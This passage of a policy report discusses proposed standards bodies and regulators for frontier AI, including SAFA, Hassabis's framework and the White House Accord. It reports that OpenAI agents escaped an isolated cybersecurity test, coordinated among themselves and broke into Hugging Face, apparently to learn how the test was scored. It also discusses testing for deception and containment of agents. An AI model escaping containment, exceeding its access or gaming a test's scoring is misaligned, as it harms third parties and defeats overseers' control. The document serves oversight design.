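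The Act would give the Commerce Department one of the tools that worked in Gujarat, the power to order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. The wording seems to let the department use a different verifier for this. The department would need its own engineers, able to run the same tests, to decide when to order an extra assessment and which of two conflicting reports to believe. The FAA had about 45 people to supervise 1,500 at Boeing, and the key engineers among the 45 did not know that MCAS had changed.

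## What standards bodies have frontier AI developers and governments proposed?

While Congress debates who should inspect AI models, developers and governments have proposed bodies to write the standards that inspectors would apply. Most of the proposed American bodies could start without a new law, which would make them quick to set up but leave companies free to withdraw.

### The Frontier Model Forum

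Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members' fees pay for its work, which includes reports on subjects such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The members and several philanthropists also put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

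The Frontier Model Forum gives competing developers a place to discuss test methods, but members do not have to follow its advice. It cannot inspect a laboratory, fine a company or delay a model's release, and no public agency reviews its work. Even Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, required its members to adopt a set of codes.

### Why developers wanted a fixed procedure

President Trump's order of 2 June made early government access to new models voluntary. Later that month, however, the administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release without established rules. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same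 treatment, so it first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in July, after testing with the Commerce Department.

Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that both companies thought the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had found. Unlike a 30-day review, an order that arrives overnight gives a developer no chance to plan a launch around it.

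Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call", but he had been discussing a standards body with officials and other developers for months before it.

### Hassabis's framework

Hassabis published his proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He wants the United States to create a standards body under federal oversight, as either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need leading researchers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let others download and adapt their models. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should have a majority.

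The body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Any organisation whose model scored above a threshold on them would count as a "Frontier Lab", whatever its size or nationality. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending.

Benchmarks measure a model's abilities more directly than revenue does, but the results depend on how the body runs the tests. Suppose the threshold is 70 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. A model might complete 60 per cent on its own and 85 per cent with software that helps it plan and retry. Its developer would count as a Frontier Lab only if the body tested the model with that software, so the body would need to specify the test conditions as well as the threshold.

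The threshold would also change, because Hassabis wants the body to update it as AI improves. If each update raised the threshold, a model that needed review in January could be exempt by December, although it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous abilities. A threshold based on a fixed level of danger would deal with this better than one based on how far a model is behind the best one.

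At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. The standards body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It could also check whether the model tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the tests can train a model to pass them without making it safer.

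Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Hassabis does not name the agency that would oversee the body, or say whether that agency could rewrite a test or hear an appeal from a lab that failed one. He also does not say who would decide whether the voluntary stage had worked. During that stage, a lab that refused a review would risk only its reputation. Hassabis expects the "frontier" label to carry prestige, which is more likely to attract a lab that expects to pass than one that expects to fail.

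Reviewing models before release may also do little to prevent harm that occurs earlier, such as during a developer's own testing. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

### Who should have the final say?

By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all supported outside testing, but they disagreed about who should control it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their plans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum, inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

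Amodei's plan would give a public agency clear responsibility from the start, but Congress would have to pass it. The body Hassabis proposes could begin as a voluntary scheme while Congress debated. Altman's proposal would also need other governments to accept American leadership.

### The administration's plan and the stalled order

The Trump administration was considering a similar body. Within days of Hassabis's essay, Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Their unnamed sources said that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that Trump had not yet seen it. Under the plan, AI developers and Wall Street firms would both help set the standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-driven cyberattacks, and developers wanted more predictable treatment.

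The reports left open who would pay for the regulator, which tests it would use and what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to supervise a private rule-maker, but its authority comes from securities law, and AI models are not securities. It would probably need new powers from Congress to keep a model that can hack a power company off the market.

The plan also had opponents. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump and his former AI czar, argued that demands for government approval of models were part of America "tying itself in knots" while Chinese developers caught up.

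The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private AI body, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, and both come from the same unnamed sources. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

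### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps for slowing AI development: developers would admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of their work and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. It promised evaluators permanent access to the company, of the kind an employee has, according to a post by Amodei in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was right, and pointed readers to his own proposal.

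Permanent access for evaluators would avoid one weakness of the inspections at the breast implant maker PIP, whose staff knew when the certifier was coming. But Anthropic promised this access voluntarily and can withdraw it, and no public agency can overrule the company. Evaluators also need a standard to judge the company against, which access alone does not provide.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

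OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its 24 September report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), gave the body's provisional name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

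According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and decide what qualifications independent auditors need. It would also turn developers' existing voluntary promises into specific practices. For example, a promise to keep a model secure might become a rule about which employees can copy its files.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. If SAFA tested models, developers would probably be paying the organisation that judged their products, and even if it only approved auditors, it would still decide who was qualified to inspect its founders.

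The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and other posts included people close to both political parties:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, a venture capitalist

Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar about leading the body. A well-known chief executive could help SAFA resist its founders, but only if the founders could not easily dismiss that person or cut the budget. The appointment rules and funding sources were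 not public.

Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round, though they could come in later if they built a more capable model. They might then face standards they had no part in writing, which is one reason critics call the plan a cartel. ETV Bharat reported a separate objection from Meta's Zuckerberg, who rejected industry-wide coordination and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products.

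Stan notes that SAFA's plan follows FINRA's model but that its enforcement powers remain undefined. Without a law like the one that makes brokers join FINRA, SAFA could punish only companies that had agreed to accept its penalties, and a company that disliked a ruling might leave. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would help, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about risk by setting up a new organisation.

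No launch of SAFA had been confirmed by early December 2026, but the companies were not yet late, since their target ran into 2027. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in mid-November that much of the testing still took place inside the companies.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

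The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and ensures that they do not hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
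3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

Unlike Hassabis's plan, the accord covers training as well as release, and the Hugging Face attack happened during training. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before that attack. Under the accord's fourth layer, a board committee that heard directly from the internal team might have learned of such concerns sooner.

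The accord's opening principle, that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, is close to Meta's position. This may explain why Zuckerberg supported it after rejecting industry-wide coordination. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, so different auditors may measure different things.

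Under the accord, no agency can overrule a company's choice of controls. There is no penalty for breaking the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission might sue a company that lied to its customers about its audits under consumer-protection law, but Trump did not name the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

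The administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 each was to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and would aim to have its board committee review compliance. An auditor hired on time could therefore start work a month before the company adopted the standards to audit. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary the day after the meeting.

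### Proposals from other governments

On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union jointly called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. Such a call does not itself set a standard, provide a budget or establish a penalty.

Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", announced in November. They agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to disclose what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. The companies also promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit reports that nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce these commitments.

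The list of signatories does not match the membership of any other proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the declaration, but Google, their partner in the plans for SAFA, did not. Cohere also signed, although its chief executive had called the large developers' plans a cartel. Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign, but the declaration remains open to them.

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory standards for frontier AI companies operating there, with a new regulator to enforce them. The announcement accompanied the results of a review into how OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety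 frameworks, or face "significant penalties". The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the companies it would cover. A country with a medium-sized market can impose such rules alone, but a developer may respond by withholding its best models from that country.

| Proposal | Who writes the standard? | Who pays? | Who can overrule it? | What follows from a breach? | Source of the details |
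|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its staff and members | Members | No public agency | No legal penalty | Public record |
| Hassabis's framework | The new body | Mostly industry | An unnamed federal overseer | At first nothing; later, no US deployment | His essay |
| Bessent's plan | The new regulator, with AI and financial firms | Undecided | Perhaps the SEC | Undecided | Unnamed sources |
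| SAFA | SAFA | Not disclosed | No government agency | Undefined | Mostly unnamed sources; OpenAI confirmed the talks |
| White House Accord | Each company, with joint meetings on standards | Each company | No outside authority | No penalty | Published text |
| Paris call | The signatories, jointly | Not disclosed | Unclear | Unclear | Public declaration |
| Australia's plan | The government | Not announced | Parliament, by changing the law | Legal penalties | Government announcement |

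## What powers would a regulator need over a consortium of frontier AI developers?

If Congress put a public regulator above SAFA, or above a body like the one Hassabis proposes, it could model most of the regulator's powers on those used in finance, electricity, transplants and aviation. But AI developers differ from brokers and power companies in several ways. One is that a model can do harm before anyone asks permission to release it, as an accident at OpenAI showed in July 2026.

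### Would a pre-release review have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a testing organisation, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

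The pre-release review that Hassabis proposes would not have covered this attack, because OpenAI was running its own test and was not asking to release anything. An earlier review might have shown that the model was good at hacking, but OpenAI would still have run its own tests, since developers need them to learn what a model can do. Outside reviewers could cause a similar accident, because they would run the same kind of test. Any standard for containing a model during tests should therefore apply to the standards body as well as to developers.

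Other American proposals would have helped only a little. Nobody outside a company can enforce the White House Accord. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report the incident, but the Commerce Secretary could have suspended the tests only if a catastrophe was imminent.

OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* contrasts that report with recent doubts about whether American state laws suit such incidents.

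### Few members, secret tests and classified findings

FINRA has thousands of member firms, while SAFA would start with three. If each paid a third of a $300 million budget, one departure would cost the body $100 million. Members' results would also be hard to keep anonymous. Suppose the body publishes only that its members' models completed an average of 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. A member whose own model completed 30 per cent can calculate that the other two scores add up to 90, so if it learns one of them, it can work out the other.

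The tests would also have to change often, because a new model may have abilities that its developer did not expect, a problem that *Frontier AI Regulation* identified in 2023. A power plant's response to cold, by comparison, changes slowly. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first.

Most safety standards are public, but parts of these tests would have to stay secret. In 2026 Scale AI published results from DualChem, 600 chemistry questions it developed with the US government's AI testing centre about methods that could produce either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale found that models answered most of the questions even after recognising the danger, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. If developers had the questions, they could train a model to refuse those 600, but it might still answer reworded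 versions.

Test results can be as sensitive as the test questions. A finding that a model can break into a particular type of power station would help both the station's owner and its attackers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies.

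### Who would do the supervising?

A regulator needs engineers who can tell whether a test is any good. In the United States, most of the government's expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Burke, 2026) describes CAISI as tiny and puts its funding at $10 million a year. IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. By comparison, the PCAOB has $362 million to supervise auditors in 2026.

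CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of CAISI's parent institute was still doing the job in addition to his own. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments of models.

Two former officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. The centre's duties already conflict, since NIST, its parent institute, expects it to resist "burdensome"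 foreign regulation of American technology as well as test AI.

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger. It has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and more than 100 technical staff, by its own count. Its chief scientist has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Public agencies can therefore recruit some of the necessary people if they have the money.

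In June a US House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, but that he withdrew a committee amendment proposing that amount because nobody knew exactly what the centre would need.

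While CAISI is short of money, it has to rely on outside experts, who may have conflicts of interest. For example, a company partly owned by a developer helped write DualChem, a government test of developers' models. The company was Scale, in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in 2025. The test questions may still be good, but CAISI would need its own chemists to be sure.

### Control over the body itself

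Congress could require the consortium to apply to the regulator for recognition, as FINRA's predecessor did, and let it impose conditions such as open membership and published pass marks. Otherwise three companies could become the national standard-setter and keep their rivals out.

Withdrawing recognition is harder if nobody can replace the body, as with UNOS. The threat would be more believable if the regulator could remove one job at a time, for example by having another organisation license auditors while the consortium kept writing tests. The government would also have to pay a second organisation to stay ready to take over the tests and software, which is expensive when there are barely enough experts for one.

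If members can withhold their fees, a company that dislikes a test can threaten to stop paying. A compulsory fee, like the one that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, removes that threat. But whoever sets the fee can underfund the consortium, as a hostile administration might if the consortium failed a favoured company's model. Congress could reduce that danger by fixing the fee for several years at a time.

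The regulator should also be able to remove directors who hide their financial interests. Public seats on the board are not enough by themselves. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which changes in the public directors' own interests can turn a board away from public priorities. However, many of the best-qualified people own shares in an AI company that once employed them, and under strict rules some would turn down the job rather than sell.

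An outside body also has to check the regulator. The Government Accountability Office reviews the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years, but an AI test that changed every quarter would go through twelve versions in that time. A yearly review would work better, and the reviewers should repeat some of the tests instead of just reading the regulator's files. They would need security clearances and computing power, and would compete with the regulator for engineers.

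### Control over the standards

A regulator would need the power to approve, change and reject the consortium's tests. If it could only approve or reject a new test, each rejection would leave the old one in force while the consortium wrote another. FERC had this problem with the cold-weather rules. The power to change a test would avoid that delay and make the arrangement easier to defend under the Constitution.

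Officials who can change a test could make it worse, through ignorance or to help a particular company. They should therefore have to publish their reasons and the results they relied on, with only the secret parts removed. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) claims in an August blueprint that the Trump administration is regularly blocking new models on unspecified criteria. If so, the government is already using this kind of power without a written standard to limit it.

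The regulator should be able to order the consortium to write a standard by a set date, and to impose its own if the consortium misses the deadline. Otherwise, members may avoid some subjects altogether. For instance, they might never write a standard on how many AI agents a developer may run at once, because it would slow down their own research.

A fallback rule is a weak threat if the regulator needs the industry's experts to write it, as the European Commission would for its AI standards. A crude rule avoids this problem because officials could write it in an afternoon. For example, the regulator could announce that developers must disconnect all their hacking tests from the internet unless the consortium produces an adequate containment standard within 90 days. The members would have a strong reason to produce something better, but if they failed, the crude rule could stop useful research.

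### Access, appeals and emergencies

A regulator would need access to the consortium's models, logs and staff, because if it depended on developers' summaries, it could miss a dangerous change, as the FAA did with MCAS. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies now grant outsiders access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also rely on voluntary testing, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

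The regulator needs a legal right to test models that a company uses only internally, read the logs of the company's tests and interview staff without their managers present. An inspector with continuous access to OpenAI's logs could have asked why agents in a supposedly isolated test were sending one another messages. Such access weakens security, because every person with access to a model gives a thief another way to reach it. Inspectors could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises. The regulator could keep near misses confidential, as INPO does, while publishing results.

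A developer that fails a test, or a company that the consortium refuses to admit, should be able to appeal to the regulator and then to a court. People who think a test is too lenient also need a way to object, just as anyone can submit critical comments on transplant policies.

A rich company could use appeals to delay every test it disliked. The regulator could limit this by keeping most tests in force during an appeal. The need to keep test questions secret is harder to resolve, because a company cannot easily argue that a question is faulty without seeing it, but seeing it makes the question useless. A security-cleared expert could examine the test on the company's behalf and report only whether the complaint is justified.

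The regulator needs emergency power to pause a training run, internal test or release within hours, because an escaped model could do a lot of damage during a 30-day consultation. The consortium could warn the regulator but should not give the order, since constitutional objections are strongest when a private body can stop a rival's business by itself.

Emergency powers are also easy to abuse. To spare developers the uncertainty that Anthropic faced over export controls in June, an order to pause work should state the danger in writing, expire within a couple of weeks unless the regulator renews it, and allow a quick appeal to a judge. Developers will still lose time to some pauses that turn out to have been unnecessary.

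### A new cyber test in 30 days

Suppose Congress has recognised a consortium of three fictional developers, Aspen, Birch and Cedar, and appointed a regulator. The consortium's cyber test gives a model 200 tasks in a copy of a power company's network. Before releasing a model that completes more than 20 per cent of them, its developer must block the public from using it for hacking.

The test uses a single agent, but real attackers might use hundreds. The consortium proposes to test a team of agents instead. Every model scores higher in a team, so the consortium also proposes to raise the limit to 35 per cent.

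| Developer | Tasks completed by one agent | Tasks completed by a team |
|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 12% | 24% |
| Birch | 18% | 31% |
| Cedar | 25% | 44% |

The change would favor Aspen and Birch, though it looks neutral because only Cedar's model exceeds the limit under either test. The limit was meant to keep the public from using a model that could complete a fifth of the tasks, and Aspen's and Birch's models can both do so when run as teams. The new limit would spare those two companies the cost of stronger safeguards, even though the better test has shown that their models are more dangerous than previously thought.

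A regulator that checked only whether the consortium had followed its procedures would miss this. One with engineers could handle the proposal like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The consortium files the tasks in confidence and publishes a summary, the proposed limit and its reasons |
| 2–12 | The regulator runs both tests on all three models; the public comments on the summary, and security-cleared outside experts examine the tasks |
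| 13 | The regulator proposes to accept the team test but keep the limit at 20 per cent |
| 14–23 | Developers and outsiders respond |
| 28 | A named official approves the test with the 20 per cent limit and publishes the reasons |
| 30 | The test applies to every model that a developer submits from now on |

If a regulator spent 90 days reviewing a quarterly AI test, as the SEC did with FINRA's day-trading rule, the test would take effect just as its replacement was due. A 30-day review would be faster, but it would leave out people who do not follow the subject closely. Approval under the shorter review could therefore expire after a year unless the regulator held a longer consultation. The emergency lung policy of 2017 would have expired in the same way.

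Fast reviews also cost money. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, so suppose the regulator runs each of the 200 tasks ten times on each of three models, under both versions of the test. At $50 each, those 12,000 runs would cost $600,000. Four such reviews a year would cost $2.4 million, nearly a quarter of CAISI's $10 million, not counting staff or any work on biological weapons.

If the regulator still missed the deadline, the SEC's rule would let the team test take effect with the weak limit of 35 per cent, while FERC's rule would keep the outdated single-agent test in place. It would be safer to require each model to meet both limits until the regulator decides. An official should approve that interim rule in advance, because the Supreme Court has not settled whether an agency's silence counts as consent.

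### Dividing a slowdown

A slowdown is much harder for a private body to manage, because its members would be deciding how much their competitors could produce. A single company can slow down without limiting its competitors. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Suppose instead that Congress authorises a general slowdown, and the regulator allows only six large training runs in the next six months.

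The regulator asks the consortium to divide the runs. The consortium allocates them by each developer's share of the computing power the industry used last year, rounded to the nearest whole run. A fourth developer, Dogwood, is not a member.

| Developer | Share of computing power | Exact share of six runs | Runs under the consortium's formula | Runs if each developer gets one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
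| Aspen | 50% | 3.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Birch | 30% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Cedar | 15% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogwood | 5% | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The formula applies equally to every developer but gives Dogwood no runs. Dogwood appeals, arguing that it has never had a serious accident and that a formula based on past size will preserve the biggest companies' lead. It proposes giving each developer one run and dividing the remaining two by computing power. Aspen, which would lose a run, replies that it employs the most safety researchers and that scarce runs should go to the companies best able to control the results.

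Both arguments are reasonable, and a test score cannot settle which is right. Like the weight given to distance in the lung formula, the choice depends on what the public wants the system to achieve. Members of the consortium should not make that choice, because every run that Dogwood gets comes from one of them. Letting them choose would also invite an antitrust lawsuit and a constitutional challenge based on *Carter Coal*. The consortium can advise on technical questions, such as what counts as a large run, but the regulator should choose the formula and publish it.

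If the appeal takes four months, Aspen may have started its third run by the time Dogwood wins. The regulator would then have to stop a run that has already cost a great deal of money or allow a seventh. It could avoid this choice by holding one run back until it has decided all the appeals, but that run would go unused in the meantime, even if Dogwood eventually lost.

Counting runs also creates a loophole, because Aspen could combine two planned runs into one larger run. The regulator could limit total computing power instead. If the limit were 600 units, Dogwood would get 30 under the consortium's formula. But if a frontier model needed at least 60, Dogwood could train one only if the larger companies were willing to sell it at least 30 more.

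People outside the industry might also object that six runs are too many, or that Birch should lose one because its agents recently escaped. A right to challenge the limit and the formula, within a fixed period, would cover the decisions that affect the public most, without the permanent litigation that would result from letting people challenge every award.

### Five design questions and three separate functions

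Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy approach the problem from the structure of the body itself. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they identify five questions that its designers have yet to answer:

- **Independence:** how can the industry pay for a body without influencing it, as banks influenced the credit-rating agencies?
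- **National security:** how should the body handle dangerous findings without becoming an unofficial branch of the intelligence services?
- **Legitimacy:** why should allied governments trust an American body that the industry funds, or the public trust one that ignores jobs and privacy?
- **Access and talent:** what guarantees access to models, and who is qualified to test them?
- **Measurement:** how can anyone certify a system that keeps changing, when the science of testing is unsettled?

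The main proposal is to separate three functions. An organisation that takes no money from AI companies would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that already runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would do the testing. For example, the RAND Corporation could contribute its experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy and Technology could contribute its knowledge of civil rights.

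This separation would stop a developer from writing a test and then paying someone to run it. But an evaluator could blame a missed danger on the people who wrote the specification, who could blame the developers of the testing software, so someone would need authority over all three organisations. The proposal focuses on money, access and staffing, and does not settle which decisions the regulator could overturn.

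The ban on industry money for specifications may also be too strict. Nguyen and colleagues want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence these standards. Taken literally, this would rule out a compulsory fee on developers, even if the regulator set it and the companies had no say in how the body spent it. Whether companies can withdraw the money matters more than where it comes from. Without a fee, the standard-writers would depend on Congress or donors, who can lose interest.

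Under the same proposal, developers would commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. There would be three levels of disclosure, with public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials. A small group with security clearances could pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. In the cyber example, everyone could learn that Cedar's model exceeded the limit, but only officials and Cedar's engineers would learn how it got into the network.

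Certification would cover a developer's methods and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day. This suits software that changes every week, and monitoring is more likely than a single test to reveal an accident like OpenAI's. But certifying procedures was not enough in Responsible Care, so certification would also need to include some measured results, such as how quickly a developer detects an agent deliberately given a chance to escape.

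### Should industry write the standards first?

The best argument for letting the developers set the first standards is that nobody else is ready. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that federal bills on audits, evaluations and shutdowns have not become law. CAISI has an acting director and a small budget. The developers have the models, most of the people who know how to test them, and the computing power, and they could agree on a containment standard in weeks. A regulator could adopt the standard later, as American cities adopt building codes. Even an imperfect written standard might also protect developers from unpredictable government orders.

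The nuclear industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) quickly, but INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An industry scheme without a regulator is more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. The first standards may also be hard to change once companies have built their systems around them. Starting early would be less risky if the consortium published its standards and reasons, admitted outside observers, and agreed to hand over its tests when Congress appointed a regulator.

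### Should a private body write them under supervision?

Supporters of a supervised body can accept most of that argument and add a public official who can reject the consortium's decisions. The consortium could pay salaries that the government cannot match and revise its tests every quarter. The regulator would decide how much danger was acceptable, change weak standards and protect outsiders such as Dogwood. Officials would need to check the tests but not write every question. This arrangement is also the closest to those that American courts have upheld.

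Supervision works only if the regulator can check the consortium's work itself. In the cyber example, the regulator needed to run 12,000 attempts to find out why a higher limit was a bad idea. With its present budget, CAISI might have to accept the consortium's figures, and the public could mistake its approval for an independent judgement. A consortium without a competent supervisor may be worse than an openly voluntary one if it is officially supervised, because people would trust it more. Congress should therefore pay for engineers to do the checking before it gives the consortium any legal authority.

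### Should the government write them itself?

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate. Five individuals also signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. They ask Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, in a letter published by ARI (2026). They also want mandatory independent audits and a federal law that leaves states free to go further.

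The signatories base their case partly on the summer's accidents. They argue that the companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what a company chooses to share. A company that gains from releasing a model sooner should not decide how much risk everyone else must bear. The government already writes safety standards for cars, and voters can remove the people responsible if those standards are too weak.

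The letter leaves open whether a private body could draft a standard for an agency to approve. If the agency could reject or rewrite every draft, the government would arguably still set the standard. The signatories' distrust of companies suggests that many of them would want the agency to write the first draft itself. ControlAI, another campaign group, goes further and proposes a ban on certain abilities, such as unauthorised self-copying, and a public regulator that licenses developers before, during and after a model's development. Such a licence would have applied to OpenAI's internal tests, which a pre-release review would have missed.

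Britain is also moving towards public standards. Its AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and is offering to evaluate companies' models. But in a November letter the institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It found no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A government can ban systems it cannot make safe, but it cannot write a reliable safety test for them until scientists know how to design one.

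Public standards would also change with politics. A president who thinks AI needs few restrictions could appoint officials to weaken the standards, and a later administration could reverse those changes. Congress could make this harder by writing minimum requirements into law, such as incident reports and outside access to internal tests. Those requirements depend less on unsettled science than a required test score does, and an agency could begin enforcing them while its engineers were still developing its own tests.
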